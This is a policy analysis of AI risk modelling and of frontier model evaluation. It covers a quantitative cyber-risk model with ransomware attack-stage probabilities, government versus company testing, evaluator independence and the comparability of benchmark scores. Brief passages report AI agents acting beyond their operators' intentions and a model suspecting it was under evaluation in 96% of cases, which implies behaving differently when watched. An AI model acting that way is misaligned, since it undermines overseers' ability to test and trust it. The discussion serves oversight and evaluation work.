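| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Getting administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 80% | 82% |
| Four other steps combined (experts did not reassess these) | 59% | 59% |
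| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 |
| Yearly loss | about $102 million | about $245 million |

Together, the modest increases multiply the baseline loss by about 2.4. This is only a rough guide, because multiplying the most likely values can give a result far from the most likely value of the product.

The full simulation gives a most likely value of $103 million for the same AI systems. This is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the baseline of $102 million is a simple product, so the closeness of the two figures does not show that AI makes no difference. The 90% range, from $9 million to $1.7 billion, is more informative. If AI systems could solve almost every task in both benchmarks, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion.

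The same calculation could help a government compare protective measures. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities, but they suggest that later versions could add a factor for the chance of getting such access. If safeguards kept half of the gangs from getting any useful help, the loss in the table would fall to roughly $174 million, midway between the two totals. The researchers have not yet estimated this factor, so the study does not show how much any real safeguard would reduce the loss.

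### What the nine scenarios showed

| Attacker | Attack | Target | Estimated harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized companies | Up, by the largest proportion |
| One to three criminals | Data theft using bought passwords | Clinics, law firms, schools | Up |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized companies | Up |
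| Gang of about ten | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, telecoms and internet companies | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware | Medium-sized companies | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware | Large companies | Down |
| Highly capable state unit | Sabotage of the power supply | Regional electricity company | Up |
| Highly capable state unit | Sabotage of the power supply | Large electricity company | Up |
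| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Defence contractor | Down |

AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. More attempts per attacker were never the main reason, because the simulated experts predicted that more frequent attacks would attract police attention and strain the gangs' equipment. The study found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to shift from medium-sized companies to large ones.

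The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removes part of the upper tail and lowers the average even if AI has no effect.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk.

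The human estimates are not a firm standard either. They came from only nine volunteers, one of whom gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues warn about the exact figures but think the results can still help rank risks. The rankings could also be skewed, however, if simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities. A scenario in which AI mainly increases the number of attackers would then look too mild compared with one in which AI mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed.

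The figures are also more than a year old. AI systems have become much better at hacking since October 2025, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The study's estimates for an AI system that can solve nearly every task are therefore probably a better guide to late 2026 than its estimates for the systems of the time. But once several models can solve nearly every task, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The researchers would then need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert judgements, which is one reason they are interested in simulated experts despite the weaknesses.

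The study also leaves out what defenders might do in response, such as using AI to find and repair flaws first. A second proposal from 2026, which Jackson and colleagues compare with SaferAI's method, includes defences alongside attacks in the Bayesian network. It is designed to estimate the probability that a threat will cross a limit set in advance. However, it can require a large number of judgements. A yes-or-no event that depends on five other yes-or-no events needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and an event that depends on ten needs 1,024.

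### Objections from a workshop of 22 experts

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. The workshop aimed to list the unsolved problems in AI risk modelling, mainly for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. The report combines the discussion with the authors' later analysis. Several authors work at SaferAI, including Malcolm Murray, the lead author of the cyber study, so the report is partly self-criticism. It did not test whether SaferAI's estimates are right.

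#### A benchmark does not measure how likely harm is

Participants broadly agreed that a benchmark score is not a measure of risk. They also worried that developers might train models to do well on a benchmark, or leave unfavourable results out of their reports. A risk model that takes such scores as inputs will have the same faults, however careful the later steps are.

SaferAI's researchers accept the main point but answer that experts can supply what the benchmark leaves out. They agree that a controlled uplift study would be better evidence, but nobody could run one with the top hacking unit of a leading state. Such a study also covers only existing AI systems, whereas experts can judge what it would mean if a future system solved a harder task.

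This is a reasonable defence of using benchmarks, but it makes the result depend heavily on the experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that researchers are partly using expert judgement to make up for weak evaluations. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the experts disagreed widely about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom, and many found it hard to infer this from the benchmark. More precise scores on the same benchmark would not have helped them. The workshop participants wanted benchmarks that fit particular scenarios, which would leave less for experts to guess.

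#### Abilities tend to rise together

An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, but according to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat such factors as independent. The number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of factors, from ten pairs among five factors to 45 among the ten in the ransomware scenario.

Ignoring these connections can make an estimate far too low. In an invented example, an attack has five steps. Half of the attackers use a strong AI system and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half use a weak one and succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate per step is 70%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent would estimate the overall chance of success at 17%. The correct figure is 31%, the average of 59% for attackers with the strong system and 3% for the others.

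SaferAI's method deals with this in three ways:

- The researchers ask how likely a step is to succeed if the attack has already got that far. In the example, most attackers who reach the later steps have the strong system. The correct answers therefore rise from 70% at the first step to 87% at the fifth, and multiplying all five gives the right total of 31%.
- They link the factors to benchmark scores, so a better score can change many of them at once.
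- In each round of the simulation, they take all the values from one expert. If an expert expects AI to help attackers a great deal at every step, those high estimates stay together.

This answers much of the objection about the chance that an attack succeeds, since SaferAI does more than multiply independent steps. But it works only if the experts correctly imagine which attackers remain at each step, and the researchers list the difficulty of the questions as a weakness. Benchmark scores also capture only some of what abilities have in common. Two AI systems with the same Cybench score may differ in how long they can work without help, which would affect several steps at once.

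Estimating all 45 connections separately might not be better, because experts would have little evidence for most of them. Jackson and colleagues note that the extra uncertainty could outweigh the benefit, and they see this as a reason to use fewer factors.

#### Nine scenarios are a small part of the total

Workshop participants thought that many current methods produce something like a lower bound, because analysts can model only a fraction of the ways harm could happen. The ransomware scenario's baseline, for example, implies about $21 million a year in ransom payments, less than 3% of the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. A lower bound can show that a risk is already too high, but not that it is acceptably low.

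A government could not solve this by adding up the nine scenarios, because they leave out most kinds of attack and some of them overlap. In one scenario, criminals steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs, and the researchers count part of the damage from the later ransomware attacks as harm from the theft. Murray and colleagues say that widening the coverage without losing accuracy would take many more risk models. The workshop participants also expected the field to need several models, partly because different policy questions call for different ones.

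Even the full simulation does not produce an exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses in a given year will exceed a set amount. Its range of $9 million to $1.7 billion expresses uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not a 5% chance of losing more than $1.7 billion in any one year. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer an exceedance probability and recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find them hard to judge by intuition.

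Risk modellers have even less to work with outside cybersecurity. SaferAI also intends its method to cover biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for any of these. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline. Loss of control has no comparable history, so nearly every number in a model of it would come from expert judgement.

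## The cases for verified company reports and for government testing

A risk model such as SaferAI's depends on the test results that go into it, and most of those come from the companies that built the AI models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers had run 68% themselves.

Some policy experts would leave most testing to the developers, require them to disclose it, and have someone else check it. Others think a government needs its own results, so public bodies must test the models and have a legal right to obtain them.

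### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter safety bill, Governor Newsom asked three academics for advice on AI policy. They and their co-writers published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular law, but SB 53 follows its "trust but verify" approach.

The argument starts from the premise that developers know the most about their models. A developer knows how it trained a model and can test it months before anyone outside the company sees it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want governments to build on the industry's expertise, starting with a duty to publish information under clear standards.

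They do not think publication is enough. Tobacco companies misled the public about smoking even though evidence of the harm was available, and AI companies could do the same. The authors therefore recommend independent checks of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers, who can reveal a test the company left out. They also recommend legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

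Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach in their November 2026 Carnegie report as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Regulating AI too early may commit a government to rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. A disclosure law can produce some of that evidence in the meantime.

The speed of change in AI is also a reason not to write test methods into law. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with testers asking a question and marking the answer. A law that required such tests would now miss much of what matters, because models can work for hours with tools and little supervision.

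UK AISI tracks how quickly AI models are improving at hacking by estimating their "cyber time horizon". This is the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend.

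Suppose a legislature fixes a set of tests and takes two years to change it. In that time, the tasks that models can complete would become 8 times as long at the older rate and about 34 times as long at the newer rate. At the newer rate, if models could complete one-hour tasks at the start, their successors could complete 34-hour tasks, and the legal test would probably be too easy to distinguish between those newer models. UK AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, but even the slower rate would be a problem for a fixed test.

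This is a good argument against putting particular tests in a statute, but a weaker one against government testing, because a public body can replace its tests whenever it likes.

### What an outside check can establish

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, describes several kinds of check in a report on third-party assessments.

An assessor can repeat the company's test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 38 of 100 tasks, where 40 would count as dangerous, but an assessor who repeats the test gets 44 (invented figures). The company may have made a mistake in running the test, a small change in the wording of the prompts may have helped the model, or the gap may be due to chance, since a model does not give the same answer every time. According to the Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or, as here, close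 to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking scheme, which the Forum acknowledges are often hard to get.

Other assessors review documents without running any tests. They can ask whether a hacking exercise tests real attacks or only puzzle-solving, or whether the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. In October 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. But a document review cannot catch a mistake made while the test was running, and the documents may describe what the company planned rather than what it did.

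An assessor can also design a new test, for instance by attacking the safeguards in a way the company did not try. This is probably the most valuable check for a government, because repeating a badly chosen test will only reproduce its misleading result.

The Forum also counts work that outsiders do because a company lacks expertise or staff. A developer without enough biologists might hire some to design a test. This can improve the test, but it does not give anyone the job of checking the company's claims.

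In the Forum's view, outside assessments can complement a company's own but do not replace them, and developers choose when to involve assessors and how deeply. A company could therefore invite checks only where it expects to do well. The Forum also admits that assessors' results are hard to compare because, without technical standards, they work in different ways. An official with four verified reports could trust each one more but still be unable to combine them.

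### The case for testing by public bodies

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues for legal powers in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). The committee praises UK AISI's work but notes that the institute is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. The institute has no guarantee of seeing a new model before release or hearing about an incident. If it considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees, the company does not have to act.

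The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Four of them bear directly on a national risk picture:

- the government has no legal power to obtain models
- nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims
- developers need not provide evidence of safety before release
- incident reporting is not mandatory

The list also includes the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's use. The committee thinks the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

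In 2024 another committee of MPs was concerned by reports that the institute could not test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at a summit in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Access seems to have improved since then. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief. But outsiders cannot easily check this. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each provided their newest models, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government does not give a running commentary on testing.

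The British government has been cautious about new powers. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get any, Feryal Clark, then a minister, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since gone further. In an exchange with the committee member Liam Byrne on 30 November 2026, he said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that they might work inside the AI companies (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Such an arrangement could suit either side of the debate, depending on who employs the experts and whether a company can refuse to let them in.

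The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that California's SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. The law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It also sets no minimum standard, so ARI says a company could comply by stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Nor does SB 53 require a company to reduce a serious risk it discovers in a model already in use.

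ARI proposes third-party audits, standards set by a federal agency, and emergency powers. It does not ask the government to run its own tests, so its position is somewhere between those of the California report and the British committee. It quotes the California report's passage on tobacco to support its case.

Independent verification is therefore common ground, and the disagreement is over three narrower points.

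- **Whose results come first.** Under "trust but verify", the company's own test is the main evidence and outsiders check it. Supporters of government testing want a public body to produce evidence that does not depend on the company's choice of test.
- **Who can refuse access.** An outside assessor usually works by agreement with the developer, which can decline. The British committee wants a legal power that would remove this choice.
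- **Who decides when the results conflict.** SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model with the company. The committee wants the government to be able to stop it.

Only the first two affect the quality of a national risk picture. A government could have excellent information about a model without the power to stop its release, and the reverse is also possible.

### What the British and US institutes do

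UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. Its work covers hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering, as well as the strength of safeguards. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, illustrates how repeated testing can track changes in capability. Models completed just over 10% of the hacking tasks that an apprentice could do in early 2024, and 50% by late 2025.

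Because the institute runs the same tests on many developers' models, it can also compare them. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so officials can use the gap to estimate roughly how long a company's safeguards can keep a new ability away from criminals.

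The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

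On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. Since all three attacked the same network, the result is strong evidence of a large improvement.

It is much less useful for comparing developers. All three models came from OpenAI, and the institute only expects to test other companies' models in the future. The two newer models cannot be ranked because both succeeded every time. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

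A public body can pass such a result directly to people who defend real networks. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* the same day, urging organisations to reconsider their risks. The NCSC also receives reports of real attacks, which developers' filings lack. Burnham told MPs that the agency had heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of that rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI.

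CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, also relies on voluntary arrangements to access closed models before release. It can test open-weight models without permission, as it did in 2025 when it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones.

#### What legal powers would not solve

Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Britain could make access to a model a condition of selling it in the country, but a company might then leave the British market. Another government could also delay access, and a British statute could do little to prevent that. Byrne, the committee's chair, said at a hearing recorded in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026) that the United States had delayed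 British access to some advanced models.

Public testers can also make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan's statement to Parliament in September 2026, described several cases from the summer in which AI agents had done things their operators did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and UK AISI had reported one of its own. An institute that tests dangerous abilities needs to contain the models as carefully as their developers do.

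UK AISI itself has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, as quoted in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an online critique of the whole practice. A model that does badly on a government hacking test might still be dangerous in a way that nobody has tested.

### Three levels of outside access

A legal right of access could be of little use to testers if it gave them only what every customer already has. Proposals for outside testing commonly distinguish three levels of access.

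- **Black-box access:** the tester sends prompts to the model and reads the replies. This can be enough to show that a model is able to do something dangerous. It is poor evidence that a model is unable to, because the model may have refused, or a better technique might have worked.
- **Grey-box access:** the tester gets some things that customers do not, such as a version without safeguards, the model's intermediate reasoning, or the chance to train it further. UK AISI had this kind of access for Zero Energy.
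- **White-box access:** the tester can examine the model's weights and internal calculations. This may help to reveal whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. It also creates the greatest risk of theft, so the tester may have to work on the company's premises, as Burnham's embedded experts could.

A team that can examine the weights for two days may learn less than one with a month to try the version without safeguards. If the company does not explain how it ran its own tests, the team also cannot tell why its results differ from the company's.

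A national risk picture probably needs at least grey-box access to every developer's models, so that officials can tell a weak model from one with strong safeguards.

### Whether companies act on outsiders' findings

Outside tests could improve a government's information without making any model safer. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to such tests. It covered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

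The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding.

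The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did not do much better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure does not measure the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce a fix without saying who found the problem. Even a careful company has a reason to say little about a fix, since the details can help attackers. The study also does not compare these warnings with problems that companies found themselves, so it cannot show whether companies take outsiders less seriously than their own staff.

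The lack of public responses is still a problem for anyone compiling a national risk picture. Suppose an evaluator reports in March that users can easily get past a model's biology safeguards, and the company says nothing. By September, an official does not know whether the weakness still exists. A wrong guess could make the risk look much higher or lower than it is.

The study does not clearly favour either side, because the findings came from both public institutes and private evaluators. A government that took over testing but left companies free to ignore the results might see little change. Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance. A disclosure law could include a duty to respond just as easily as a law on government testing could.

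### The dispute over evaluators' independence

Outside evaluators may depend on the companies they assess. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts internal tests and also examines who pays for external ones. A few evaluators appear repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

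This shows a conflict of interest, but not that any evaluator changed a result. The researchers could also see only disclosed funding. A better test would compare the findings of funded and unfunded evaluators given the same model and the same access.

Evaluators can depend on companies for access as well as money. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, and UK AISI is in this position even though taxpayers fund it. A company may also control what an evaluator can publish. In his exchange with Burnham, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect real secrets, but readers of the public version cannot tell which ones do.

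People also move between the organisations involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is now at OpenAI, and one of that report's writers has joined Cal OES, which receives the SB 53 filings. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose all three moves and state that the work was done before them. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to evaluate it, so a rule against such moves could leave governments with hardly anyone to hire.

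A government could at least make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator, much as New York will make developers pay for its new office but not let them choose its staff. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on developers' permission, since a company could not punish a critical evaluator by shutting it out.

The online critique goes further. Its author argues that evaluators let companies proceed until somebody proves a model dangerous, when companies should have to prove it safe. This objection applies to government institutes as much as to private ones. The objection would matter less if the law required approval before release, but the regulator would then need tests that can provide good evidence of safety, and current tests are much better at revealing dangers.

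### Five questions that separate the three views

People who favor a single quantitative risk model, verified company reports or government testing all want better evidence about AI risks. Which group is right depends largely on the answers to five factual questions.

1. **Can results from different developers be put on one scale?** If analysts can adjust for differences in tasks, tools and elicitation, verified company reports may be enough. If they cannot, somebody has to run the same tests on every model. A quantitative model needs one or the other, because it treats equal scores as equal abilities.

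2. **Can approval and audit correct for a company's interest in the outcome?** "Trust but verify" depends on outsiders being able to find a weak test or a missing result. If companies can usually hide these from an auditor, the case for government testing becomes much stronger.

3. **When risk models disagree, does combining them give a better estimate than choosing one?** Supporters of a single model need some reason to prefer it to its rivals. If several models together do better, a government should commission more than one, whoever supplies the test results.

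4. **Do the risks from separate developers add up to a national total?** Company reports cover one developer at a time. If the same criminals use several companies' models, or one trick defeats all their safeguards, adding the separate estimates could give a badly wrong answer even if each estimate is correct.

5. **Can anyone check a combined estimate against what happens?** If real attacks and near misses can reveal errors within a few years, a government can start with a rough quantitative model and improve it. If they cannot, the estimate will rest mainly on trust in the people who made it, and their independence will matter even more.

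## Whether results from different developers can be put on one scale

A quantitative risk model treats equal test scores as equal abilities. Developers' current reports seldom support even a ranking of their AI models, because two companies can run tests with the same name that measure different things. If one developer's AI model scores 40% on a biology test and another's scores 60%, an official usually can't conclude that the second knows more biology.

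Two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) gave different comparisons of the same OpenAI models. The test, from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks for the cause. In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, suggesting no improvement. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti describe the case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) and suggest that the easier version had reached its ceiling and could no longer measure the improvement.

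Anthropic used the harder version for Claude Opus 4 a month after the o3 report, and Google DeepMind used the easier one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An official comparing the three published scores could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order.

### Three biology reports side by side

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed the biology tests in the reports on three models from 2025. The table compares these tests and adds the danger levels each company uses in 2026. Google's levels come from a framework by Google DeepMind (2025), which the company extended in April 2026.

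| | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Biological only | Mainly biological | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological |
| Main tasks | Long virology tasks, evading the screening of DNA orders, computational biology | Questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, finding errors in lab work | Multiple-choice questions, plus open-ended questions that experts assessed |
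| Use of ProtocolQA, a test on lab procedures | Part of a larger set | Rewritten with open-ended answers | Multiple choice |
| Elicitation | Version that seldom refuses, tools, extra thinking time | Longest possible answers | No details listed |
| What the pass mark was meant to detect | Help for unskilled attackers; faster work by state programmes | "High" capability | "Uplift Level 1", with an earlier alert threshold |
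| Danger levels in 2026 | CB-1: known weapons. CB-2: novel weapons | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels and, in some areas, Tracked Capability Levels |

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High level, while Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its alert threshold. Google relied more on multiple-choice questions than OpenAI did and used its own threshold, so readers cannot tell from these verdicts how much the models differed, though the difference may be as large as the verdicts suggest.

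Newer reports use harder tests, but their results are still difficult to compare. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. That month OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on every biology test for Critical, OpenAI's highest level. These results are not equivalent, though an official might read both as "dangerous, but not extremely dangerous". Anthropic based its judgement partly on weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. OpenAI mostly asked its model to predict unpublished laboratory results, such as how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. A model could predict such results well but be a poor substitute for an expert, or the reverse.

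Cybersecurity results are no easier to compare. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro considers how much a model could reduce the cost of a serious attack. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model that made ordinary attacks far cheaper might concern Google without meeting that condition.

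### How one model can get several scores

Some differences in results have nothing to do with a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains good examples, because OpenAI describes many of its tests in detail.

Refusals alone can change a score substantially. On TroubleshootingBench, a test of 156 questions about laboratory errors, GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If the adjustment leaves out the refused questions, the model refused about a quarter of the questions. Both scores are above OpenAI's pass mark of 36%, but a developer with a pass mark of 55% could have reported a pass or a fail, depending on which score it used.

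The number of attempts can matter even more. In ExploitBench, a hacking test, OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each software flaw and credits everything it achieves in any of them. If a model succeeds in 30% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five tries 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Two developers could therefore accurately report 30% and 83% for identical models if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed five.

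Testers may also be working with different versions of a model. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. Even after release, a model may have two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A hacking test of Fable could therefore produce a much lower score than the same test of Mythos.

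Scores also depend on who marks the answers. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI marker with three human experts. The AI marker put the answers in a broadly similar order but gave them 18 to 24 more points out of 100, so *FUSE* uses it only to rank models. A developer that set its pass mark with human markers and then switched to an AI marker could reach a different verdict on the same model.

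Comparisons with humans have similar problems. OpenAI's pass mark for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 biologists with PhDs, so it depends heavily on how the best three or four did. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had, so the virology comparison made the model look better than it was.

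OpenAI warns readers that they should generally not compare its latest safety scores with those in its earlier system cards, because its policies, test questions and graders change. Comparing its scores with another company's is even riskier.

### What developers leave out

An official could adjust for some of these differences if the reports described them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up a checklist for this purpose in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. Its 28 criteria concern six subjects:

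- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would be worrying
- how many questions there are, and how someone marks them
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards and elicitation
- the scores, their margin of error and the number of runs
- how well humans or other models do on the test
- what the developer concludes, and what result would have changed its mind

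Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show these to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

In October 2025, Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

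For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had supplied part of the information, and for eight of those at least one had supplied all of it. No company did as well on its own. OpenAI met 11 of 20 criteria at least partly for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its questions on biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The companies also left out different information. For virology, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

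No company met any of the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were:

- an example question, without which readers cannot tell whether a private test asks for facts or for planning
- a full description of elicitation
- a statement of what results would have led the company to a different conclusion

The missing elicitation details are the biggest obstacle to comparing developers' results. Without them, an official cannot tell how much of a gap between two scores comes from the models and how much from the testers' effort.

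Reports may well have improved since then. OpenAI gives the pass mark for most of the biology tests in its 2026 card and explains how it chose that mark. Reed and colleagues also examined only three reports, and they think reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. For example, they found no human comparisons in Google's report, but the Future of Life Institute lists such comparisons among its contents. The two groups may have read different editions.

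### How often independent scores agree

STREAM covers only one kind of danger. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines public AI testing as a whole. By June 2026, its database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Many of these tests measure ordinary skills such as mathematics, so the findings are only indirect evidence about tests of dangerous abilities.

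The researchers first checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answer is. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had reported the same test of the same model, the outsiders supplied 17% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none.

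One organisation's score can seldom be checked against another's, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored a model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. GPT-5, for instance, scored between 84.7% and 98.9% on the same set of mathematics problems, depending on who reported the result.

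That does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable, because the 181 cases are a tiny, non-random part of the database and the threshold ignores differences due to chance. Some conflicts may also arise because different models were recorded under the same name. For example, the database contains scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on one test, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. A government would also have to check that scores listed under one name came from the same model before it combined them.

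Reuel and colleagues worry that developers could present a complete report as evidence of a good test. A company could describe every detail of an easy, badly chosen test and get full marks for completeness. McCaslin and colleagues likewise describe STREAM as a standard for reporting, not for testing. Better reports would help an official see which results to set aside, but they would not make the rest comparable.

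### What a failed test can show

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task can clearly do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given the wrong tools, too little time or a poor prompt. Its performance in the test is therefore only a lower bound on what it can do. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

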